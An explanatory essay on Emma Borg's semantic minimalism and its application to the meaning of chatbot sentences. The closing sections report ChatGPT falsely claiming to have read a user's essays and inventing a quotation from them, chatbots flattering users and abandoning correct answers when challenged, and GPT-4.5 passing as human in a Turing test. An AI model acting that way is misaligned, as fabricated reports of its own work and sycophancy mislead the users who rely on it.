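# Emma Borg's semantic minimalism and the meaning of machine-generated language

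## What does a sentence mean on its own, according to Borg?

Semantic minimalism is the view in the philosophy of language that a sentence has a literal content of its own, which is true or false and comes from its words and grammar with very little help from context. Minimalists call this minimal content. People usually understand more from an utterance than its words spell out. Someone who hears a friend at an open cupboard say "There is nothing to eat" thinks of that kitchen and of food the friend would like, although neither is mentioned in the sentence. Minimalists hold that the hearer adds such details from the situation. Their main opponents, the contextualists, hold that context regularly enriches even the literal content, beyond anything the words and grammar call for.

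Emma Borg, a philosopher of language, defended minimalism in *Minimal Semantics* (2004) and, against a wider range of opponents, in *Pursuing Meaning* (2012). She has since written about how people understand one another's reasons for acting and about the sentences chatbots produce.

### Saying and meaning

Both camps start from the work of the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". In the first, spots that mean measles are evidence of measles, and nobody can consistently add that the patient doesn't have it. In the second, a person means something by a remark, and may be mistaken or lying. Grice defined this second kind, speaker meaning, by the speaker's intention to produce a belief in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". The teaching handout *Grice on Meaning* splits the definition into three parts.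 The speaker intends the audience to believe something, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it because of that recognition.

Each part is needed. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, Anne says "I know where the keys are", and wants her audience to believe just that. If she had instead left the keys in view for a housemate to draw the conclusion himself, she would have intended the belief without meaning anything by what she did, since her plan would work just as well if he never guessed it. If she had dangled the keys in front of him, he would have seen what she intended, but the keys would have convinced him whatever he thought of her intentions. His belief depends on recognising what she wants him to believe only when she speaks.

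Speaker meaning can go far beyond the meaning of the words. Grice's best-known example is a letter of reference. In Borg's version, the whole letter for a philosophy job reads "Jones has nice handwriting". The writer has said something about handwriting but meant that Jones is a poor philosopher. Grice called this further content an implicature. The reader infers it by assuming that the writer is being cooperative and working out what such a writer could mean.

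In *Semantic content and utterance context*, Borg and Fisher (2021) find two requirements in Grice's account of what a speaker says. What is said must stay close to the conventional meaning of the words, with context doing little more than supplying references and resolving ambiguities. It must also be part of what the speaker intends to communicate. These requirements often conflict, and minimalists and contextualists disagree largely about which one to give up.

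### The milk in the fridge

Charles Travis, in *The Uses of Sense* (1989), devised a case in which they do differ. A fridge holds no milk except for a puddle at the bottom, and someone says "There is milk in the fridge". Sæbø (2010), in *The molecular meaning of milk*, describes the two situations that Travis compared. In one, the hearer wants milk for his coffee, and the remark seems false. In the other, the hearer has just cleaned the fridge, the speaker looks inside and makes the same remark, and it seems true. The fridge and the words are the same both times, and none of the words is ambiguous or of a kind that people ordinarily think of as changing with context.

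The contextualist takes both reactions at face value. Said to the coffee drinker, the sentence expresses something like *there is milk in the fridge suitable for coffee*, which is false. If so, word meanings and grammar do not determine when a sentence is true. Travis accepts this and goes further than most who share his verdict. According to Hansen, in *Just What Is It That Makes Travis’s Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, Travis thinks that the meaning of a word only constrains what people can use it to talk about. For him, truth and falsity belong to what somebody says with a sentence on a particular occasion. A reasonable judge's understanding determines what was said, and no finite list of contextual factors captures what makes a judge reasonable.

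Borg holds that the speaker's sentence was literally true in both situations. Using tea instead of coffee, she told Mölder (2025) in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures* that the failure was pragmatic, because she wanted milk for her tea and did not get it. This lets the sentence keep the same content throughout, but it commits Borg to saying that our sense of whether a *speaker* has told us something true is a poor guide to whether the *sentence* is true. She must also explain why a true but useless sentence seems false. Sæbø presses a version of this point. Suppose someone warns you that there is a bull in the field, knowing that the bull is the harmless Ferdinand. The warning is insincere, yet the sentence still seems true. If misleading the hearer were enough to make a true sentence seem false, this one should seem false too.

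Hansen has some doubts about how far we can rely on these reactions, based on an experiment he ran with Emmanuel Chemla on a similar example by J. L. Austin. Austin described a man who drives over a child's go-cart in his hurry to reach a riot, and declared that the man did so deliberately but not intentionally. Some participants read the story with Austin's verdict, some with the opposite verdict, and some with no verdict. Reversing the verdict reversed people's judgements, and those who read the story alone did not agree with Austin. The experiment did not test Travis's milk example, and Hansen thinks that Travis's cases can be redesigned to address the problem. The result is still a reason not to base a theory of meaning on two quick reactions to that example.

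Borg also objects that the contextualist's enrichment has no natural stopping place. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she uses the sentence "John's cart is red". If the literal content can include that John is *pushing* the cart, why not that he is pushing it outside the mall, or on the sidewalk near the Potomac? Everyone agrees that a comparison with the colour of a Ferrari would be an implicature. But once the literal meaning includes some content that no word calls for, she sees no principled way to exclude the rest. The same problem arises with the milk, since the content could include that it is suitable for tea, that it is fresh, or that there is enough for two cups. Contextualists can answer that the content need only exclude the possibilities that matter in the conversation, though Borg and Fisher suspect that they will find this hard to spell out.

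### The four theses

*Pursuing Meaning* defines minimalism by four theses, which Pinder, in *Borg’s Minimalism and the Problem of Paradox*, quotes in full. In slightly plainer words:

1. Every well-formed declarative sentence has truth-evaluable content. One can hold it up against the world and see whether the world fits.
2. Syntax and word meanings fully determine that content.
3. A natural language contains only a limited number of context-sensitive expressions.
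4. A hearer can recover the content without access to current speaker intentions. Borg's slogan is that this takes "word reading" and not "mindreading".

Mount (2012), in a review of *Pursuing Meaning*, notes that Borg does not treat these claims as equally basic. Formal semantics has long held that sentences have truth-evaluable content and that their parts and structure determine it. Borg prefers to see the other two claims, that few words are context-sensitive and that content is independent of the speaker's intentions, as consequences of that approach.

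The theses leave context some room. Who "I" refers to depends on the context, but the word's own meaning includes the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. Borg admits context only where something in the vocabulary or the syntax requires it, and nothing in the word "milk" requires considering the hearer's purposes. The hard cases are demonstratives such as "that bottle", and sentences such as "Jill is ready" that seem not to express a complete claim. The word "current" in the last thesis also matters, because Borg thinks that words have meanings only thanks to the intentional practices of past speakers.

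A semantic theory of this kind, in Pinder's description, has one axiom for each word and one for each way of putting words together. The truth condition of a sentence then follows by deduction. Take it as settled which fridge is in question, and treat "in the fridge" as a single unit to save steps:

- (a) "Milk" applies to something if and only if it is milk.
- (b) "In the fridge" applies to something if and only if it is in the fridge.
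- (c) A sentence of the form "There is A B" is true if and only if A and B both apply to some one thing.

By (c), "There is milk in the fridge" is true if and only if there is something that "milk" and "in the fridge" both apply to. By (a) and (b), the sentence is therefore true if and only if something is milk and is in the fridge. The puddle is milk and is in the fridge, so the sentence is true. The contextualist's verdict requires another premise, about fitness for tea, and none of the words in the sentence supplies it.

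### Why believe in minimal content?

Part of Borg's case is an argument that formal semanticists have always made. Borg offered Marshall the sentence "Every evening my pet chinchilla likes to eat seven blueberries", which few people can have met before but nobody has trouble understanding. There are indefinitely many such sentences, so speakers cannot have memorised the meaning of each. They must work out the meanings from a finite stock of words and rules, and axioms like (a) to (c) describe how. This is a good reason to think that sentence meaning is compositional, but it does not yet rule out contextualism. A contextualist can agree that hearers start from the words and rules, but hold that the result needs enriching before it is true or false.

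The argument in *Minimal Semantics* that is meant to close this gap draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that parts of the mind are modules. A module is a specialised system that does one job by its own rules and uses little of what the rest of the mind knows. In vision, for example, two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Fodor thought that language comprehension was more or less modular too, as *Fodor's Legacy*, an essay in *Inference*, explains. But anything might be relevant to working out what somebody intends, from her tone of voice to last week's quarrel, and the best one can do is choose the explanation that fits the evidence best. A system with restricted information and fixed rules cannot reason in that way. As a review of the book in Times Higher Education summarises it, a language engine that had to consult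 open-ended context to reach something true or false could not be one of Fodor's modules. If a module does deliver the literal meanings of sentences, those meanings cannot depend on the speaker's current intentions.

If semantic processing is modular, a hearer's guesses about the speaker's point cannot influence it. This does not require the hearer to finish the semantic processing before starting to guess. Borg told Marshall that she accepts that hearers may start guessing before the sentence is over, and may never consciously entertain the minimal content. She also said that she does not know whether the mind is modular, and that other sciences will have to help decide.

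Critics doubt that the argument would persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Borg. Mount calls it almost circular, because it holds that we need minimal content since only that kind of content suits a computational model of comprehension, and that we need such a model since a formal semanticist will accept no other. Pinder disputes the step from what the module outputs to what sentences mean. If the only sentence on a whiteboard is "The sentence on the whiteboard is not true", the usual kind of rules imply that it is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. Our mental rules may well produce this contradiction, since a module can work well with inconsistent rules. But a correct theory of meaning cannot contain a contradiction, so the module's output and the sentence's meaning would differ. Every theorist has to address this paradox, but Borg cannot adopt a logician's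 solution and assume that people's minds already used it.

The modularity argument makes minimal content attractive if a still unsettled hypothesis about the mind is true. Borg's other argument doesn't depend on that hypothesis. She uses it to answer the objection that minimal content is useless because nobody communicates it, and she starts from the commitments people hold one another to.

Borg (2017), in *Explanatory roles for minimal content*, distinguishes two kinds of liability for what one conveys. Conversational liability comes in degrees and covers the various things a speaker gets across. Strict liability is all-or-nothing and covers the literal content of the sentence. Her main example, from the philosopher Jennifer Saul, is a rich fundamentalist who will leave her fortune to Jack if he has lived by Christian teaching. Jack's friend knows that the children came before the wedding,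 but tells her "Jack got married and had two children", hoping she will conclude that the wedding came first. She does. The friend has misled her, but most people would not call it a lie, apparently because the sentence does not give the order of events. If *and then* were part of the literal content, the friend would have lied. On Borg's account, a liar intends to convey the literal content, which she believes to be false, while someone who merely misleads utters a literal truth in order to convey something else. The speaker's intentions therefore help determine whether she lied or misled, but what her sentence meant is determined by its words.

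Courts draw on the same distinction. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man who had tried to trade a gun for drugs faced a mandatory additional prison sentence under a statute about anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" in a drug crime. He argued that he had not used the gun as a weapon. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that Congress could have written "as a weapon" and had not. The case parallels the earlier example of milk in the fridge. A literal reading helped the defendant in an English case, where the court quashed the conviction of a man who had bitten off someone's nose, because the offence was to "stab cut or wound" and the judges took those words to require an instrument. Borg claims that no one can describe what these judges were doing without allowing that the statutes had a content apart from what their drafters probably had in mind. She does not argue that literal readings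 make good law.

There is also experimental support. Young children often accept "Big Bird is wearing a scarf or a hat" when he is wearing both, but adults reject it because they hear "or" as excluding "both". The children are judging the sentence true or false, so they must have grasped something that can be true or false before adding "but not both". Sternau and colleagues (2015), whom Borg cites, found that adults too treat the bare linguistic meaning differently from enriched contents when judging what a speaker has committed herself to and what she could deny. These findings show that people can access and use minimal content, but not that a module computes it.

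Saul herself doubts that minimal content draws the line between lying and misleading in exactly the right place. Her counterexample is Bill Clinton's statement, under questioning about Monica Lewinsky, that there "is no improper relation". Listeners took him to deny that there had ever been one, and his choice of tense is a textbook case of misleading without lying. But on a strict minimalist reading, the sentence means that there is no improper relation between any people anywhere, which is plainly false. Borg suggests that the sentence's grammar may include an unspoken "between us". If it doesn't, she says, Clinton uttered a trivial falsehood while conveying something else, as people do whenever they speak loosely, and he deceived people but did not lie. This reply is plausible, but it limits the role of minimal content. If listeners excuse a literal falsehood whenever it is obviously not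 the speaker's point, then minimal content determines what he is accountable for only when he puts that content forward or uses it to defend himself.

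## How far can literal meaning do without the speaker's intentions?

In the milk example, we assumed it was clear which fridge the speaker was talking about, but a hearer often has to work this out. Suppose you are looking at a row of bottles and someone says "That bottle is empty". The words alone don't pick out one bottle, so you seem to need to find out which one she has in mind before you know what she has claimed. Yet Borg's fourth thesis is that a hearer can recover literal content without access to the speaker's current intentions. Borg told Mölder that thinking about this problem pushed her towards the philosophy of mind and the general question of what it takes to know another person's mental states.

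### That bottle

Some context-sensitive words, which philosophers call indexicals, cause little trouble. A hearer can apply the rule for "I" without knowing what the speaker is thinking. The rules can get complicated, since "now" on a postcard refers to the time of writing but "now" in an answerphone greeting refers to the time somebody hears it. A demonstrative such as "that bottle" causes more trouble, because it seems to refer to whatever the speaker uses it to refer to.

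Borg (2009), in *The Place of Referential Intentions in Linguistic Content*, puts the problem as an argument:

1. What some expressions contribute to a sentence's content depends on the speaker's state of mind.
2. Working out a speaker's state of mind takes inference to the best explanation.
3. According to minimalism, hearers recover literal content by deduction alone.
4. So minimalism cannot account for what those expressions contribute.

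One way out is to deny (1) and say that something public fixes the reference. Speakers don't have to point, since "that man" can refer to a soldier who has just fainted dramatically on parade without anyone pointing at him. Philosophers who take this view therefore add other cues, such as what stands out in the scene and what the conversation has already mentioned. A good example supports them. Several people are admiring a red Porsche, and one says "That is my favourite car", privately intending a white Jaguar parked round the corner. Any competent hearer will think she referred to the Porsche, and she will find it hard to deny this afterwards.

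Borg thinks a defender of intentions has two replies. He can count only intentions to communicate, which would exclude private ones like this. Or he can say that the speaker did refer to the Jaguar but failed to communicate this. The second reply fits badly with Borg's own view that people are strictly liable for the literal content of what they say, since it would make the speaker liable for a claim that nobody present could have recognised.

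Borg objects that public cues never single out one object. A finger pointing at a dog also points at its collar and its colour, and only the speaker's intention makes the dog the referent. What stands out in a meadow depends on whether you are interested in the birds, the flowers or the insects. Speakers can also refer to one thing by way of another, as when someone points at a painting to refer to the painter or the person who hung it. Borg doubts that any list of conventions could cover all these cases, and even a complete list would not determine which convention the speaker was relying on.

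Another option is to deny (2) and say that we simply see what people intend. Some psychologists and philosophers have based this idea on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. But a person can pick up a cup with the same movement whether they want to drink from it or examine its design, and an observer's mirror neurons would then fire in the same way. Borg concludes that the speaker's intentions do fix the reference of a demonstrative, and that hearers have to infer them.

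She therefore accepts (1) to (3) and denies that (4) follows. Suppose the speaker intends the third bottle in the row. Her intention makes "that bottle" refer to it, but the content of her sentence is just that this particular bottle is empty, and includes nothing about her intention. Borg claims that a hearer can grasp this content while thinking of the bottle only as the one the speaker is referring to with those words. He could therefore understand the sentence with his eyes shut. To take the bottle off the shelf, he would have to identify it in some further way, and for that he would need to know what she has in mind.

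Borg takes a more formal version from the linguist James Higginbotham. If the speaker of "This is red" uses "this" to refer to *x* and to nothing else, then the sentence as uttered on that occasion is true if and only if *x* is red. Anyone who knows English can know that this conditional is true without knowing what *x* is.

This separation between grasping the content and identifying the object goes back to the third chapter of *Minimal Semantics*. *Pursuing Meaning* keeps it and, like the 2009 paper, holds that the speaker's intentions fix the reference. Mount finds this the least convincing part of the later book, because a person who can think of the bottle only as "the one she means" does not seem to know which claim the speaker has made. Borg replies that nobody has a principled account of what more the hearer should know. We use demonstratives for abstract objects and absent people,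 and even for someone we can identify only by the seat she will occupy tomorrow. Borg also accepts that the resulting content is thin, as one would expect from a minimal theory. Mount complains that this restates the view without explaining why the objection seemed so strong.

I would put the difficulty elsewhere.

The speaker's intention still helps determine the content, because if she had intended the fourth bottle, the same words would have been about that bottle. So hearers can grasp the content of a sentence containing a demonstrative without access to the speaker's intentions, even though the content depends partly on them. Borg (2018), in *Millikan, Meaning, and Minimalism*, puts the fourth thesis more strongly, saying that a current speaker's mental states do not constitute semantic content. She adds that demonstratives make this claim difficult to maintain, and that minimalism still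 lacks a satisfactory account of them. Not everyone accepts that intentions fix reference. *Proximal intentions intentionalism*, for example, argues that one attempt to correct that view's wrong predictions fails.

Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, the other main defenders of minimalism, can more easily allow speakers' intentions a role in literal meaning. In *Insensitive Semantics* (2005) they define the view mainly by a short list of context-sensitive expressions, which includes pronouns, demonstratives and tense. That definition allows a hearer to consider the speaker's intentions to find out what "that" refers to. According to *Semantics/pragmatics distinction*, which criticises their position, they make semantics supply the references of all indexicals, even those that depend on what the speaker intends to communicate. Borg (2007), in *Minimalism versus Contextualism in Semantics*, shares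 their general outlook but argues that their minimalism is not minimal enough. She excludes mindreading because she wants a module to be able to compute literal content, a commitment Cappelen and Lepore have not made.

### Ready for what?

"Jill is ready" contains no demonstrative, but it too seems to leave the speaker to supply something, namely what Jill is ready for. Contextualists argue from such examples that words and grammar often don't produce anything true or false without help from context. Borg and Fisher report that Robyn Carston thinks this may always be so, and that François Recanati has considered the view that there are no minimal contents at all.

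Bach (2006), in *The Excluded Middle*, presses the objection from a position much closer to Borg's. He agrees that context contributes very little to what sentences mean, but he thinks that some grammatical sentences do not express a complete claim. He calls their contents "propositional radicals". "Art is hungry" expresses a complete claim, because Art can be hungry without being hungry for anything in particular. "Art is ready" does not, because, Bach says, nobody could mean that Art is just plain ready. "Steel isn't strong enough" has the same problem, since steel is strong enough for some purposes and not for others.

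Cappelen and Lepore had said that "Art is ready" is true if and only if Art is ready. Bach answers that if the sentence is incomplete, so is this statement of its truth condition, which uses the same words. In *Kent Bach on Minimalism for Dummies*, Cappelen and Lepore respond that they never committed themselves to the claim that every complete sentence expresses a proposition. Borg cannot give this response, because that claim is her first thesis.

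Borg's own reply depends on the sentence. Some words may contain a hidden place for context to fill, so that "Jill is ready" works like "Jill is ready for that". The speaker's intention would then fix what "that" refers to, and Borg could repeat what she says about the bottle. But she wants to keep the list of context-sensitive words short, and every word she treats this way adds to it.

Alternatively, the sentence may contain an unspoken "for something". It is then true if there is anything Jill is ready for, and no hearer needs to know what the speaker had in mind. But on this reading "Jill is ready" is nearly always true, and "Jill is not ready" is nearly always false. A father who says "Jill is not ready" while she hunts for her shoes has uttered a literal falsehood if she is ready for lunch. Bach remarks that no one who says "Art is ready" means that Art is ready for something or other.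 Borg can accept this, since she doesn't require anyone to communicate the minimal content, but here again the literal content is of little use for holding a speaker to account.

Borg also allows that some of the problem sentences may be ambiguous, and that our sense that others are incomplete may be mistaken. Mount finds each suggestion plausible but the collection ad hoc, while granting that the phenomenon may just be messy. Different words may well need different treatments. But Borg's thesis covers every well-formed declarative sentence, so a single sentence that none of her suggestions can explain would refute it.

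Cappelen and Lepore's more aggressive defence is that incompleteness would spread to every sentence. If we must ask what Art is ready for, they argue, we could just as well ask of "John went to the gym" how he went, how long he stayed, and whether he was sleepwalking. Bach replies that we can ask these things, but the sentence is true or false whether or not anyone answers them. He admits that it is sometimes hard to tell which sentences are complete.

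If Bach is right, Borg would have to give up the claim that every declarative sentence is true or false by itself, but she could still keep the speaker's intentions out of sentence meaning. On Bach's view, a hearer gets the whole content of the sentence "Art is ready" from its words and grammar, and the speaker's intentions matter only to what the speaker means by uttering it.

### Which sentence was it?

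Ambiguity raises a problem even for complete sentences. Gasparri (2014), in *Minimal Semantics and Word Sense Disambiguation*, uses the example "A pupil was in the middle of the classroom". Hearers take "pupil" to mean a child, although it can also mean the opening in an eye. Grammar sometimes rules out a meaning, as in "Mark found that the show was boring", where "found" cannot mean "located". But no rule of English excludes the eye meaning of "pupil" in Gasparri's sentence. Hearers exclude it because they know what classrooms usually contain, and Borg's language module is supposed to work without that kind of general knowledge.

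Gasparri considers several stages at which Borg might place the choice of meaning. Hearers might choose a meaning before the module starts work. But experiments suggest that they briefly activate every meaning of an ambiguous word, and they cannot use the word "classroom" as a clue before they have processed it. General knowledge might instead stop the module from completing the unwanted reading, but Fodor's modules always run to completion once triggered. Or the module might deliver both readings and leave the rest of the mind to choose.

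This last option looks best for Borg. Gasparri objects that the module could then no longer give a hearer the literal content by itself. That objection is fair against a theory of how people understand each other in conversation, but it is weaker against a theory of what sentences mean, because each reading still comes entirely from words and grammar, and choosing a reading adds nothing to its content.

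Gasparri also offers minimalists a different reply, that an apparently ambiguous sentence is really two sentences that look and sound alike. "Some boy loves every girl" would be two sentences, one true if a single boy loves all the girls and the other true if each girl has some boy who loves her. Each sentence then has one literal content. But Gasparri points out that this assumes we have already determined which sentence we are dealing with.

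His worry is about how hearers find out which sentence a speaker uttered. One can also ask what makes it a fact that the speaker uttered that sentence and not the other. Say a biology teacher has taken apart a large model of an eye and left the pupil on the classroom floor. She tells a colleague "A pupil was in the middle of the classroom", and he pictures a child. It is natural to say that he has mistaken one sentence for another, and that he is wrong because of the word she intended to use. Someone could appeal to public cues instead, but here the cues point to a child. Minimalism gives the content of each sentence but presupposes that something settles which one she uttered. In Marshall's interview, Borg lists disambiguation, along with finding references, among the "relatively well-behaved" ways in which context contributes to what a sentence says. Gasparri's example suggests that disambiguation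 isn't so well behaved, at least if hearers may need any part of their knowledge of the world to do it.

### Current intentions and past ones

Borg can therefore claim that literal content is independent of the speaker's intentions only under certain conditions. A competent hearer who knows which sentence someone has uttered can grasp its literal content from the words, the grammar and the rules for any context-sensitive expressions, without finding out what the speaker has in mind, provided the sentence is complete. If the sentence contains a demonstrative, the speaker's intention may fix what the content is about, and the hearer may have to think of that object simply as the one the speaker is referring to. In other cases, the speaker's intentions make no difference to the content once she has chosen her sentence. Borg's example in the interview with Marshall is "Current political relations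 between the US and North Korea are strained", whose literal content anyone can recover without knowing what led the speaker to say it.

Borg still gives intentions a role in how words get their meanings. She told Marshall that the letters "d-o-g" would not mean *dog* unless beings with intentions had a practice of using them to stand for dogs. A semantic theory starts from the meanings that such practices have produced. In Borg's example, it can specify what "London buses are red" means, but it does not explain why "red" means red and not blue. That explanation belongs to metasemantics, the study of what gives expressions their meanings.

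The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed one such explanation, which Borg discusses sympathetically, though she disagrees with Millikan about how much context adds. People go on using "dog" to share information about dogs because this has worked often enough for both speakers and hearers. If hearers never responded by thinking of dogs, speakers would stop using the word for that purpose. On this account, the word's meaning depends on a history of people using it for their own purposes, not on what any one speaker is thinking today.

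## What does Borg say about the sentences that chatbots produce?

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then train it further to answer users. In November 2024, Borg told Mölder that the outputs of LLMs are meaningful because they are well-constructed sentences of a recognised natural language. But she considered LLMs doubtful conversational partners, because their output is geared to what is likely and convincing, which can differ from what is true. She advised people to use and enjoy them, but "do not trust them", and to do their own checking when something matters.

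Borg also called LLMs black boxes, saying that we know they predict the next word but not what their internal states represent. She left open whether they have intentions, are agents, or deserve moral consideration, yet she thought we should "certainly" treat their sentences as meaningful. This suggests that she doesn't think the meaning of the sentences depends on what happens inside the machines. That view fits her fourth thesis, that a hearer can recover literal content without access to the speaker's current intentions. She did not mention minimalism in this part of the interview, so the connection is an inference from her books.

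In 2025 Borg published an article on the subject, "LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms", in the journal *Inquiry*. She begins her entry on chatbots and meaning in *A philosophically informed glossary of key concepts in AI* by saying that a sign has meaning when it "conveys information or stands for something". This covers Grice's measles spots as well as words. By Grice's own test, a chatbot's sentences seem to differ from the spots. Spots cannot mean measles if the patient doesn't have it, but a chatbot can output "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", which seems to mean that Barcelona is the capital although it isn't. The sentence therefore appears to have the second of Grice's two kinds of meaning, which he explained by a speaker's intentions. This counts against a sceptic who might say that a chatbot's output has meaning only as a symptom does, by being evidence of what was in the training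 text.

### Turing's game and Searle's room

Borg told Mölder that the older debate about machines set two thought experiments against each other. In the first, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, who each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes the test if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. According to Borg, the moral of Turing's test is that we should credit a system with intentions and meaning if its behaviour is good enough.

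John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, is meant to show the opposite. In the version in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone who cannot read Chinese is in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce fluent answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not sufficient for meaning, so a computer program could behave perfectly and still lack understanding.

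Borg said that we now have systems that "absolutely pass Turing tests". In an earlier experiment that used a simplified test, people talked to a single partner and judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. Turing's own version is harder, because the interrogator can compare the machine with a person directly. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran that version with five-minute conversations. When they instructed GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. When GPT-4.5 had only minimal instructions, interrogators picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

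These results support what Borg said about the machines' behaviour. They also help explain why she doubts them as conversational partners, since GPT-4.5 could win only by making someone falsely believe it was the human. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and they judged by style and conversational flow far more often than by knowledge or reasoning.

Passing the test may not show that a machine thinks, because intelligent behaviour doesn't prove thought, as Stanford Law School's *Can Machines Think?* (2026) argues, even though a thinking machine should probably be able to behave intelligently. Whether the machine's sentences mean anything is a separate question. Suppose someone passes a question about the capital of Spain into Searle's room, and the person inside sends back the Chinese for "Madrid is the capital of Spain" without understanding it. Chinese readers outside understand the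 sentence and can look up whether it is true. A minimalist can therefore accept everything Searle says about the person in the room and still hold that the sentence is true.

Stevan Harnad developed Searle's argument into one about words. He compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and argued that at some point the symbols must connect to something outside language. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that models that learn only from text can meet this requirement. But even though Harnad's learner doesn't know what the words mean, the dictionary's definitions are meaningful, thanks to the people who speak Chinese. In the same way, a minimalist can say that the word "Madrid" already refers to a city, whether or not an LLM has its own connection to that city. A sceptic will reply that this applies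 to the LLM's output only if that output really is the English word.

### Madrid is the capital of Spain

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss an example from Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. A user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude, "What is the capital of Spain?", and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". They ask only whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning, and so is true, and set aside whether *Claude* means that Madrid is the capital.

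On Grice's account, we would have to find out whether Claude intended the user to believe that Madrid is the capital, to recognise this intention, and to believe it for that reason. If Claude had no such intentions, it meant nothing by what it produced. Anthropic's engineers have intentions, but probably none of them had this answer to this user in mind. Grice was defining speaker meaning, so a further argument is needed to conclude that the *sentence* means nothing either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes that argument, on the grounds that LLMs lack the intentions that meaningful outputs require.

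A minimalist would look at the words and grammar, then at Spain. Treating "the capital of Spain" as a single unit, as with "in the fridge" earlier, we need three axioms:

- (a) "Madrid" refers to Madrid.
- (b) "The capital of Spain" applies to something if and only if it is the capital of Spain.
- (c) A sentence of the form "A is B" is true if and only if B applies to what A refers to.

By (c), the sentence is true if and only if "the capital of Spain" applies to what "Madrid" refers to. By (a) and (b), it is true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. Madrid is the capital, so the sentence is true. None of these steps mentions Claude, and the same steps show that "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" is false.

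Borg contributes to this argument the general theory in her books and the remark in the interview that LLM outputs are meaningful sentences of a natural language. The application to Madrid is an inference from these. It goes slightly further than the remark, because Borg told Mölder that the outputs are meaningful but did not explicitly say that they are true or false. That they are true or false follows from her first thesis, provided they are well-formed declarative sentences.

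Even this simple sentence depends partly on context, because the present tense makes it a claim about the time at which Claude produces it. If Spain moved its capital after Anthropic had finished collecting training text, the sentence would then be false, even though everything Claude had learned from supported it. This dependence is not a problem for minimalism, because a user can find out the time without knowing anything about Claude's mind.

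The name is harder to explain. Several towns in the United States are called Madrid, and if the word referred to the one in Iowa, the sentence would be false. No user who had asked about Spain would take it that way, but something must also make the word refer to the Spanish city, as with the biology teacher's "pupil". For a human speaker, it is natural to appeal to the word she intended. If Claude has no intentions, Borg needs a different answer, such as the conversation so far or how the name is used in the texts Claude learned from.

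Borg holds that a speaker's intention fixes what a demonstrative refers to, which makes it harder for her to explain how some chatbot sentences have complete content. Stone and Stojnić describe a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were strongest, it answered that it would know "by reading them". Any reader takes "them" to refer to her essays. But if Borg treats this pronoun like a demonstrative, and ChatGPT has no intentions, then nothing makes "them" refer to the essays and the sentence has no complete content. In the interview, Borg said that LLMs "pay attention to syntax and context", which may explain how they produce a suitable pronoun, but not what makes it refer to anything. She could say that "them" picks up an earlier phrase in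 the conversation, or that Guinzburg's intentions fix the reference. Either reply would keep the sentence meaningful, but Borg would have to say why "that bottle" doesn't work the same way.

### Can a chatbot be a conversational partner?

Borg's second claim rests on what hearers must assume about speakers. She told Mölder that to be a good conversational partner, she has to assume the other person is mostly aiming to tell her the truth. She thinks nobody can assume this about an LLM.

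Without that assumption, a reader loses much of what she would normally learn from a text. The reader of the letter about Jones's handwriting could infer that he is a poor philosopher only by assuming that the writer was being cooperative. If a chatbot produced the same letter unprompted, she would have much less reason to draw this conclusion, since the lack of praise for his philosophy might reflect only the letters in its training text. She would still know what the sentence says about Jones's handwriting, and she could check it by asking for a sample. Borg doesn't make this argument in the interview, but it explains how her two claims fit together. Her advice to check what a chatbot tells you makes sense only if its sentences have content that can be checked.

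Guinzburg's conversation illustrates both claims. ChatGPT called the first essay she linked to "a stunning piece", although it had not retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it was reading "every word" and praised a phrase about Instagram that she had never written. Later it told her that it had been unable to open one of the essays but could usually read those on the website Medium, though it had not read those either.

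Stone and Stojnić argue that we cannot describe what went wrong here without treating the outputs as meaningful. ChatGPT invented a quotation only if its sentence means that the phrase is in Guinzburg's essay. The argument also applies to developers who want their chatbots to be honest, since they define honesty to include not fabricating information. A sceptic can answer that users read a meaning into the text, and that the complaint is about the beliefs they form as a result. But the most straightforward account of Guinzburg's complaint is that ChatGPT's sentences were false.

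Guinzburg could tell that ChatGPT's sentences were false just by looking at her own essays, but their falsity alone doesn't make them lies. On Borg's account, a liar intends to convey a literal content that she believes to be false. Whether ChatGPT lied therefore depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, which the conversation doesn't show.

### Do chatbots aim at the truth?

Borg described an LLM's aim as "to convince, to say what is predictable and likely". These are separate aims that come from different stages of training.

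In the first stage, the model learns to predict which text is likely to come next. How often the likely continuation is true depends on the topic. Almost every text that names the capital of Spain says it is Madrid, so the likely answer is true. But there is no such agreement about what a little-known essay says about Instagram, so a plausible invention may be as likely as any other continuation.

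In a later stage, developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. This is closer to aiming to convince, and it can work against the truth. Stone and Stojnić report research by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people often prefer a response that convincingly supports their mistake to one that disappoints them. They also found that many chatbots give more positive feedback on work the user is invested in, and frequently retreat from correct answers when users challenge them. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Borg had noticed it too. She said that if you tell a chatbot its answer is wrong, it will very often reply "You are absolutely right". This was one of her reasons for doubting that chatbots would soon write good philosophy books, which need more consistency.

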